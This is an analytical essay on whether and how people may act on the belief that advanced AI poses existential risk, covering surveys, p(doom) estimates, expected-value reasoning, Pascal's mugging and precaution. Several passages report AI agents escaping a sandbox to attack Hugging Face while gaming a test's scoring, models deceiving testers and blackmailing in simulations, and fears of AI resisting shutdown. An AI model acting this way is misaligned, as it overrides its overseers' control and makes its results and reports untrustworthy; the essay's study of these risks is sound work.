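# Acting on the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and how those who act are judged

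## What do these people believe, and what have they done about it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some researchers, executives and members of the public believe that artificial intelligence (AI) will pose such a risk once it becomes much more capable. Some of them have acted on this belief by resigning from well-paid jobs, giving away money, dismissing a chief executive, founding companies, breaking the law in protest and, in a few cases, allegedly turning to violence. Nobody knows whether they are right, so people disagree about whether such an uncertain belief can justify these acts, and about whether to judge those who act by their reasons, their conduct or the results.

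### The belief in steps

The argument begins with the claim that AI may come to exceed people at most tasks. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces this idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humans need make, and to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge. Both had in mind what is now called recursive self-improvement, in which people build an AI that can improve its own design, the improved system designs a better one, and the cycle speeds up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier laboratories (the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities advancing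 faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

Engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than programming its aims directly, and they cannot yet reliably tell what aims it has learned. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky, who uses "aim" to mean a state of the world towards which a system calculates and plans, as a chess program aims for checkmate. An aim in this sense requires neither consciousness nor malice. Those who believe advanced AI could be catastrophic worry that a system will learn aims its makers never intended, and that nobody will notice while it is still weak.

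A small example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on computer-security problems. The agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, chiefly to work out how the test scored them and to outwit it.

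The last step is that people may be unable to correct such a system. Almost any aim gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the aim afterwards. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the fear that a sufficiently autonomous system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this could lead to extinction even without hostility, because a powerful system might find other uses for the matter in human bodies and the resources people depend on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the strongest version of this view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on large-scale AI risks, describes a less dramatic route in the Los Angeles Times'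 *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He says people are handing power to AI themselves by delegating decisions to it one at a time.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show that humanity would go extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that human populations live far apart and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor. The usual form of the belief doesn't require extinction, because it also includes permanent disempowerment. People also use "doom" loosely to include catastrophes that humans cause deliberately, for instance with a biological weapon that an AI helped design.

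### In what sense it is speculative

Nobody has built the kind of machine the argument describes, so there are no past cases for counting how often things go wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and now warns about them, told the BBC in September 2026, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

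Klainerman, a mathematician, doubts the first step of the argument, that AI will reach self-sustaining improvement. He observes that AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go within a framework that people had fixed, and that newer systems that rewrite parts of their own software still fall far short of a self-sustaining acceleration. He compares this to the attempt to make living cells from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. The comparison is a fair warning that progress on the parts does not guarantee the whole, but it leaves open whether the whole is possible. Some of the dangers Hinton mentions, such as an AI that designs viruses, also would not require self-sustaining improvement.

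The observed evidence comes from present systems. Researchers at Anthropic have seen models deceive their testers and resort to blackmail in simulated settings, but Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that these were controlled tests, which do not show an immediate threat of extinction. The attack on Hugging Face happened outside a simulation, but nothing about it was irreversible. The belief that AI could be catastrophic therefore rests on argument about what a far more capable system would do with similar tendencies. Anthropic, itself on the believers' side, wrote when explaining why its founders started the company that almost everyone who has said such things about their own work "has been wrong, often laughably so".

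### In what sense it is less marginal

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, partly because some people were worried about advanced AI while others ignored the subject or thought it science fiction. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*). Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposes no remedy and gives no probability, so people who put the risk at anything from 1% to 90% could sign it in good faith.

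Surveys are better evidence of how opinion is spread. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled authors from the main AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which the median answer to a question about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts published the next round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The fullest account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

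The doubling of the median overstates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers, 10% is the next round number after 5%, and the mean hardly moved. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the project thinks that staff of the frontier laboratories are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they did. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, and the survey's own team cannot fully explain the gap. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, suggested that the 2023 round leaned towards alarm. Grace replied to this and other complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she argues that misunderstandings have led people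 to underrate the method. The safest reading is that a large share of published researchers do not think the risk negligible, though the precise level they give deserves little weight.

In September 2026, the argument reached the general public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger gave this as his own view, not the company's, and called the risk from present models low. Paul Christiano, who was then joining OpenAI's board, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a figure he called "ridiculously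 high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In a mid-September Politico poll in six Western countries, an average of 12% of respondents agreed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

Someone who acts on this belief in 2026 can point to a good part of the field that takes it seriously, which was harder to do in 2012. That matters when judging the person, although it doesn't make the belief truer.

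### What the numbers mean

Insiders call a person's stated probability of such a catastrophe their "p(doom)". These estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Several of those in the table come from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which does not specify exactly what each person was estimating.

| Who | Probability | Of what | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | "doom" | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 |
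| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | "doom" | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction | SMARTmania, autumn 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | "doom" | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | Axios, 2025 interview |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | extinction within a decade | Financial Express, September 2026 |
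| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | extinction within a decade | International Business Times, September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | under 0.01% | "doom" | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 |

These numbers are degrees of belief, and nobody has derived them from a count of past events. They are also answers to different questions. One 2025 list gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, and another gives it as 50%. A panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030, but IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. The same article cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%.

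Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the question. At a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer before anyone spoke was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure for 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who come to a talk on extinction tend to be worried already. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models gave a median answer of 10% to the survey question, and that their answers varied far less than those of human experts. Their agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because such models are trained on much the same human writing.

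Axios notes that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The difference between one person's 10% and another's 20% therefore means almost nothing. A gap as large as that between 0.01% and 10% is informative, because it separates people who think the argument fails from people who think it may well be sound.

### Who is involved

Many of the arguments took shape in the rationalist community, the network around Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the internet forum LessWrong. Effective altruism is an overlapping movement whose members try to find and do what helps others most, and it has become a large funder of work on AI risk. The frontier laboratories employ many believers, but believers disagree about whether to work there. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not think his research there reduced the danger,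 while Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks the technology needs real government oversight. Hinton and Bengio came to the belief from outside these circles, after long careers in mainstream AI research.

Their critics also disagree with one another. Sceptics such as LeCun and Klainerman think the catastrophe improbable or the reasoning unsound. Advocates of faster development, some of whom call themselves effective accelerationists, argue that delay also does harm, because cures arrive later and rival countries get ahead. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than at present and 34% chose slower. Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, object that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI does now, and that it comes from people who have invested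 billions in AI companies. The same survey gives these critics some support. In it, 83% of researchers saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that helps to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio notes that the same person can give both answers, since a risk can be remote in daily life and still too large to ignore.

### Weighing the odds, and who pays

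People who act on a small or uncertain chance often appeal to expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a house has old wiring. An electrician puts the chance of a fire at 1%, a fire would cost the owners $50,000, and a repair costs $300. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.01 × $50,000, or $500, so the repair is the better choice, even though there is a 99% chance that the house wouldn't have caught fire without it.

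Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, actual or expected. Suppose the bad wiring is next door, and the neighbour refuses to repair it and is away for the weekend. A consequentialist would decide whether the couple should break in and fix it by weighing the lower chance of fire against the chance that they botch the job and the loss of trust among neighbours. Many other people would say that it is her house, and that weighing the consequences doesn't settle whether the couple may break in.

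About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting later generations. A person who finds the argument for catastrophic risk only slightly plausible can therefore still feel bound to act on it.

Much then depends on who is harmed if that person is wrong. If someone risks her own salary on a belief that others find silly, they have little standing to object. Coxon's resignation was like this, since he bore most of the consequences himself. Other acts affect an institution to which the actor owes duties. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, although people dispute how far fear of AI motivated the directors. Still other acts affect people who never agreed to the risk. The clearest case is the attack on Altman's home, allegedly by someone who feared what AI would do.

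These categories overlap. A resignation also strains a family and a team, and a protester who blocks an office door risks a conviction but also disrupts everyone inside. The hardest people to place are those who founded a frontier laboratory because they feared the technology and hoped to build it more safely than others would. They broke no law and many of them grew rich, but if their fear is sound, a mistake would harm everyone alive.

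## How likely must a catastrophe be before acting on it is reasonable?

Suppose the chance that AI causes human extinction is 5%, and a donor can pay for a research post that removes one millionth of that risk, lowering it to 4.999995%. Nobody could measure the change, yet the post saves 400 lives in expectation (0.05 × 0.000001 × 8 billion). Very few people have any other way to save 400 lives, which is why some believers give up careers or savings for efforts that will probably make no difference.

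If the donor could have saved one person from malaria with the same money, the post breaks even at an extinction risk of 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% is just below that threshold, and the believers' estimates are far above it.

### When nobody knows whether an act helps

The calculation assumes that the research does some good. But research that makes AI systems more obedient may also make them more profitable, and so bring more powerful systems sooner. Suppose the post has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one millionth and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. It then saves an expected 0.51 × 400 − 0.49 × 400, or 8 lives, and breaks even only if the risk of extinction is at least 1 in 160, or about 0.6%. If the odds are reversed, the result is an expected loss of 8 lives.

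The chance that the post helps matters more than the probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), which people often argue about. Doubling p(doom) from 5% to 10% only doubles the value of the post, but a drop of two percentage points in the chance that it helps turns a gain into a loss. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a harmless form of it from a serious one. In the harmless form, a man who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and one of those children may have a murderous dictator as a descendant. But walking past her could have the same result, and he has no reason to think either choice more likely to lead to it, so the two possibilities cancel out in his expected-value calculation.

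In the cases Greaves considers serious, which she calls complex, there are reasons to think an act's long-run effects will be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh them. She gives the example of malaria nets. Charity evaluators count the young children the nets save, but saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments don't cancel out just because the disagreement is unresolved. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

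The research post is a complex case. Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If *p* is the chance that the post lowers the risk, its expected value is 400 × (2*p* − 1) lives. If a donor thinks the evidence leaves open any probability from 45% to 60%, the expected value ranges from 40 lives lost to 80 saved. Under the most permissive rule Greaves considers, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so the donor may either pay or keep the money. Under a stricter rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, so neither choice is permissible. Greaves also allows that the idea may be mistaken, in which case a rational donor should settle on one probability and act on it.

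Cluelessness is a poor argument for doing nothing, since the donor is just as clueless about the effects of doing nothing. But it does weaken the claim that anyone must act, and the case for any plan that accepts a certain harm for a speculative benefit. If only the consequences count, an act that is sure to kill ten people looks clearly justified if it is expected to save 400, and wrong if it is expected to save 8.

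### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the believers' reasoning with Pascal's wager in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Many people reject the wager because it relies on an infinite reward. Yudkowsky showed that the same problem arises when the reward is finite but large enough.

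In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. Even the far smaller number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion levels high. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But a gigantic number takes only a few symbols to write, so he can enlarge the threat much faster than he loses credibility, and the expected deaths from refusing him remain enormous. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, but admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI built to follow such calculations might pay.

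In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells a version with more manageable figures. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. So the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet.

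Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, but it's hard to find a rule that avoids it without causing other problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, using a story about a dying man. God gives him a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 0.999 probability of working. The man agrees, and the devil then offers 100 years at a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998. Every swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a per cent, so every swap seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the man dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

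Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain good, so the man is right to make every swap. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability, so he should stop there. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C, so he can think every swap an improvement and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first.

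The proof starts from a prize that is guaranteed. Unless the theory is timid, a large enough increase in the prize will always make up for a slight drop in its probability. A finite number of slight drops can bring the probability as low as one likes. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble, with its tiny chance of an enormous prize, is better than the guaranteed prize, and the theory is reckless.

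Timid policies can have implausible results, even though timidity sounds like common sense. One such policy is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But ten years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, so whether the man should ignore the prize would depend on how finely he describes it. Another is to put an upper limit on how much value there can be. If a great many good lives already existed in distant galaxies, the universe might be close to that limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people on Earth out of extreme poverty would count for almost nothing.

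Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) defends the view, known in decision theory as fanaticism, that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain, large good if the possible outcome is good enough. In his example, someone can give $2,000 to a malaria charity and save one life for certain, or give it to speculative physics research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson argues that the research is the better choice. He says anyone who denies this must let today's choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. He also thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. Jurors, for instance, are equally likely to convict on a fingerprint match whether the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

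The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws the opposite lesson from Beckstead and Thomas. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that decision theory fails when the values are huge, and that people can then rationally do without it. The evidence about jurors also gives him some support. If people handle small probabilities so badly, they should distrust their own estimate that a mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being honest, and any calculation that relies on such an estimate.

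### Is AI risk such a case?

A believer who puts the risk at 5% is acting on a probability 500 trillion times as large as Pascal's, and the 8 billion lives at stake belong to people who exist. Nobody calls homeowners fanatics for repairing wiring over a 1% chance of fire. The believer can reject fanaticism and still think a 5% risk of extinction deserves a great deal of effort.

Although the risk of extinction is 5%, the chance that the research post would prevent it is only 1 in 20 million. If she ignored chances that small, she would never pay for the post. But if a million donors could each remove one millionth of the risk, and they all ignored small chances, none of them would give, even though together they could have removed the whole risk. The same reasoning applies to voters in a large election. Small contributions are therefore reasonable when they are part of an effort that could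 plausibly succeed, though she still has to show that AI safety research is such an effort.

The comparison with Pascal fits better when believers count future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor object that some people in AI safety treat the harm of extinction as almost unlimited, because it would prevent all possible future lives, including simulated ones. Even a tiny probability of extinction would then outweigh every other concern. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates this problem with a mugger who claims no magical powers. He asks a stranger in a pub to buy him a pint, and his argument relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will affect it.

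In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the arithmetic behind these vast numbers. He considers a simple model in which every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. Someone who removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds *f* × *v*, whatever the value of *r*, so removing one millionth of the risk is worth one millionth of a single century. It is worth no more to someone who thinks the risk is high than to someone who thinks it is low, because people who survive this century face the same danger in the next.

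Defenders reply that the risk need not stay constant. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could reach safety afterwards, which would make surviving this century far more valuable. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a large fall in risk. Some believers expect a well-made superhuman AI to cause this fall by protecting people from later dangers, but that is at least as speculative as the fear that AI could be catastrophic. Thorstad's model does not change the figure of 400 lives, because those are people alive today.

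To defeat that smaller argument, a sceptic has to show that the risk is much lower than several per cent or that the proposed act does not reduce it. One way to argue for a lower risk is to count the steps a catastrophe would require. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios need a long series of conditions and fail if any one of them does. If five steps each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all five is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. Moderate disagreements about each step therefore lead to a large disagreement about the result. Yampolskiy replies that there are many routes to a dangerous AI, including somebody building one to do harm, so refuting one scenario does not refute the others.

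In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that an AI that improves itself would probably not keep speeding up, because good ideas become harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks. This is a serious objection to the idea of a sudden leap in capability. It has less force against Krueger's scenario, in which people hand over decisions to AI one at a time, because that doesn't require such a leap.

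Some believers think the risk shouldn't be presented as a single figure. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives about 1.6% as his best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but stresses that such averages mislead when the uncertainty at each step covers several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

### Belief, evidence and precaution

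Even a well-argued estimate of 5% rests on little direct evidence. The mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. He imagined a shipowner who doubts an old ship, talks himself into believing it is safe, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford blamed him for the belief itself, because he had no right to it on the evidence he had.

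Clifford's principle counts most heavily against people who are nearly certain, whether they expect catastrophe or safety. Critics can apply it to Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.9% but concedes that the evidence is weaker for future superintelligent systems than for present ones, since nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. It applies just as much to an executive who assures the public that a new AI system is harmless, because the shipowner's mistake was to believe that his ship was safe. It counts less against someone who puts the risk at 10%. She thinks AI probably won't kill everyone and acts because of the remaining chance, and Clifford accepted that people must often act on probabilities when they lack the evidence for belief.

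In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James replied to Clifford that some choices are momentous, can't wait and can't be settled by evidence, so waiting for proof is in effect a choice. James was defending religious faith, but believers in AI risk reason in much the same way. They argue that if the first conclusive proof that people can't control a system is that they have lost control of it, waiting for proof means accepting the risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) compares waiting for proof to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning.

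James's argument can also support the other side. A patient with an incurable disease faces a momentous choice that can't wait too, and may decide to put her faith in rapid progress. The choice also isn't always as stark as James's argument requires. Humanity may have to either build superhuman AI or refrain, but an individual can donate a little, study the question for a year or do work that would be useful in any case. The argument best supports people whose options will disappear while they wait, and gives much less support to anyone who could have gathered more evidence first and did not.

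Governments have a related rule, the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, the principle would answer the objection that nobody has yet proved the danger, but it would not show that any particular measure is worth its cost.

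Stronger versions of the precautionary principle drop the condition about cost and require precautions against any serious possible harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule forbids every course of action, because precautions carry risks too. If AI would speed up the search for cures, slowing it down would threaten serious and irreversible harm to the people who die waiting, so the rule would forbid both building AI and refraining from it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version, which applies only when the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable and people care relatively little about the benefits they give up.

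People disagree about whether AI meets that last condition. A healthy person in a rich country may be content to wait twenty years for better medicine, but someone with a fatal illness won't be. The best argument for caution is that extinction leaves nobody to correct the mistake, whereas people can end a needless pause. But this argument assumes that the pause is reversible and that a less careful developer would not take the lead during it.

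### Can these probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a government may have to act before there is proof, but argue that it should not rely on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction, because forecasters have no sound way to produce one. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried to use animal extinctions and the industrial revolution in the same way, but these are no guide to whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. That figure would describe today's technology rather than the more advanced AI that people worry about.

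A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to work out how often a large one should come. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing similar exists for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. They point to a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12% for extinction from AI by 2100, with a median of 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%. A donor considering the research post with 51% to 49% odds breaks even if the risk is about 0.6%, so she should pay if she trusts the AI experts'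 median but not if she trusts the superforecasters'.

A forecaster's record can't settle whom to trust, because someone who greatly overrates rare disasters can still have a superb record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second overstates every risk below 1%, sometimes enormously. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method, and around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

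Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In their view, an official who bans the release of an AI model owes the public an explanation, and citing experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% is not enough if those experts can't explain their figure. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably make a catastrophe more likely.

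Molly Hickman of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, defends using numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that people who avoid probabilities fall back on words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

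Hickman's main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The winter before, newspapers published confident and contradictory predictions. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for forecasting wars, but it gives little support to forecasts of extinction. Unlike extinction, invasions have happened many times, and the forecasters learned within weeks whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for events of that kind.

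She is more persuasive about Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy advice. If restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely, she asks, by how much? A reader similarly commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in advance by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a defensible view about how governments should behave, but it doesn't show which policy is safer.

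Another reader raised a problem for both sides. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much that policy would change the risk, which it can't work out from an overall p(doom). Similarly, the donor can't work out from a 5% risk whether the research post saves 400 lives or 8.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their criticism at governments and allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their essay therefore gives little reason to criticise someone who leaves a job or gives away savings because she puts the risk at 5%. She doesn't owe strangers a justification for what she does with her own career, though she would if she wanted to make them sacrifice something too.

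### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2021 Yampolskiy could say that there was nothing to test. Since then AI agents have entered real systems without authorisation, most prominently in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack is evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their makers never intended and can escape the limits people set for them, which are two steps in the argument for catastrophe. Because the target was a real company, people can no longer dismiss such behaviour as confined to staged experiments.

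The later steps in the argument have gained much less support. Breaking into a system was close to the computer-security work the agents already had to do. The attack does not show that they had a lasting aim to gain power, or that they could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down. It is even weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system could kill everyone.

How far the attack should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely the attack was if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. If it was twice as likely, a person who put the risk at 5% should move to about 9.5%, and one who put it at 0.01% should move to about 0.02%. Both have learned the same thing from the attack, but they still disagree almost as much as before.

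People should also revise their estimates proportionally more when an event surprises them. Hickman imagines an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. One person had given such an attack an 80% chance and AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and she raises her estimate of catastrophe only to 10.2%. A sceptic had given the attack a 1% chance and catastrophe one in a million, and he raises his estimate to one in a thousand. Hickman is right that the sceptic should make the larger revision, but one in a thousand is too high. Since he gave the attack a 1% chance, he can't consistently go above one in ten thousand. By the same reasoning, a believer who had expected something like the attack on Hugging Face should hardly have become more worried when it happened, while a sceptic who had thought it nearly impossible has more to reconsider.

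The attack is a stronger argument for ordinary security than for any particular estimate of p(doom). Isolating such agents better would make sense even if the risk of extinction were zero.

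## Should people be judged by what happened or by what they could have known?

Clifford's shipowner lost his ship and everyone aboard. Clifford argued that he would have been exactly as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Most people, however, blame an owner whose ship sinks far more than one who took the same risk and whose ship arrived safely.

The same problem comes up with people who act on a fear of AI. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% might leave a frontier laboratory to campaign for regulation. People could then judge her belief that the risk is 10%, her decision to leave given the evidence she had, her conduct in carrying it out, or the result.

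An employee who quits over AI risk may have weighed the evidence carefully and still chosen badly, because she could have done more good by staying. She may have chosen well but lied about her employer when she left. Or she may have done everything well and achieved nothing, because someone equally able took over her work the following week. A good result doesn't show that someone reasoned, chose or behaved well either. If a man throws a brick through a laboratory's window and happens to delay a dangerous product, the delay doesn't make his decision any wiser.

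People often treat a judgment about one of these as if it settled another. A critic who points out that the world hasn't ended is judging the result, and still has to show that the researcher's belief was unreasonable. Similarly, a friend who praises her honesty hasn't shown that leaving was sensible.

### Actual and expected consequences

Consequentialists disagree about whether the rightness of an act depends on its actual or expected consequences. The philosopher Frank Jackson argues for expected consequences in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). He describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve the complaint but not quite cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

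Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, relief is worth 80 and John's death is worth −10,000. Drug A has an expected value of about 80, while drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000), or −4,950. Jill should obviously prescribe A. But if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, prescribing A is wrong, and Jill knows this because either B or C would cure John. On this view, if she gambled on B and he recovered, she would have done the right thing, even though she took a 50% risk of killing him that no sensible patient would want a doctor to take.

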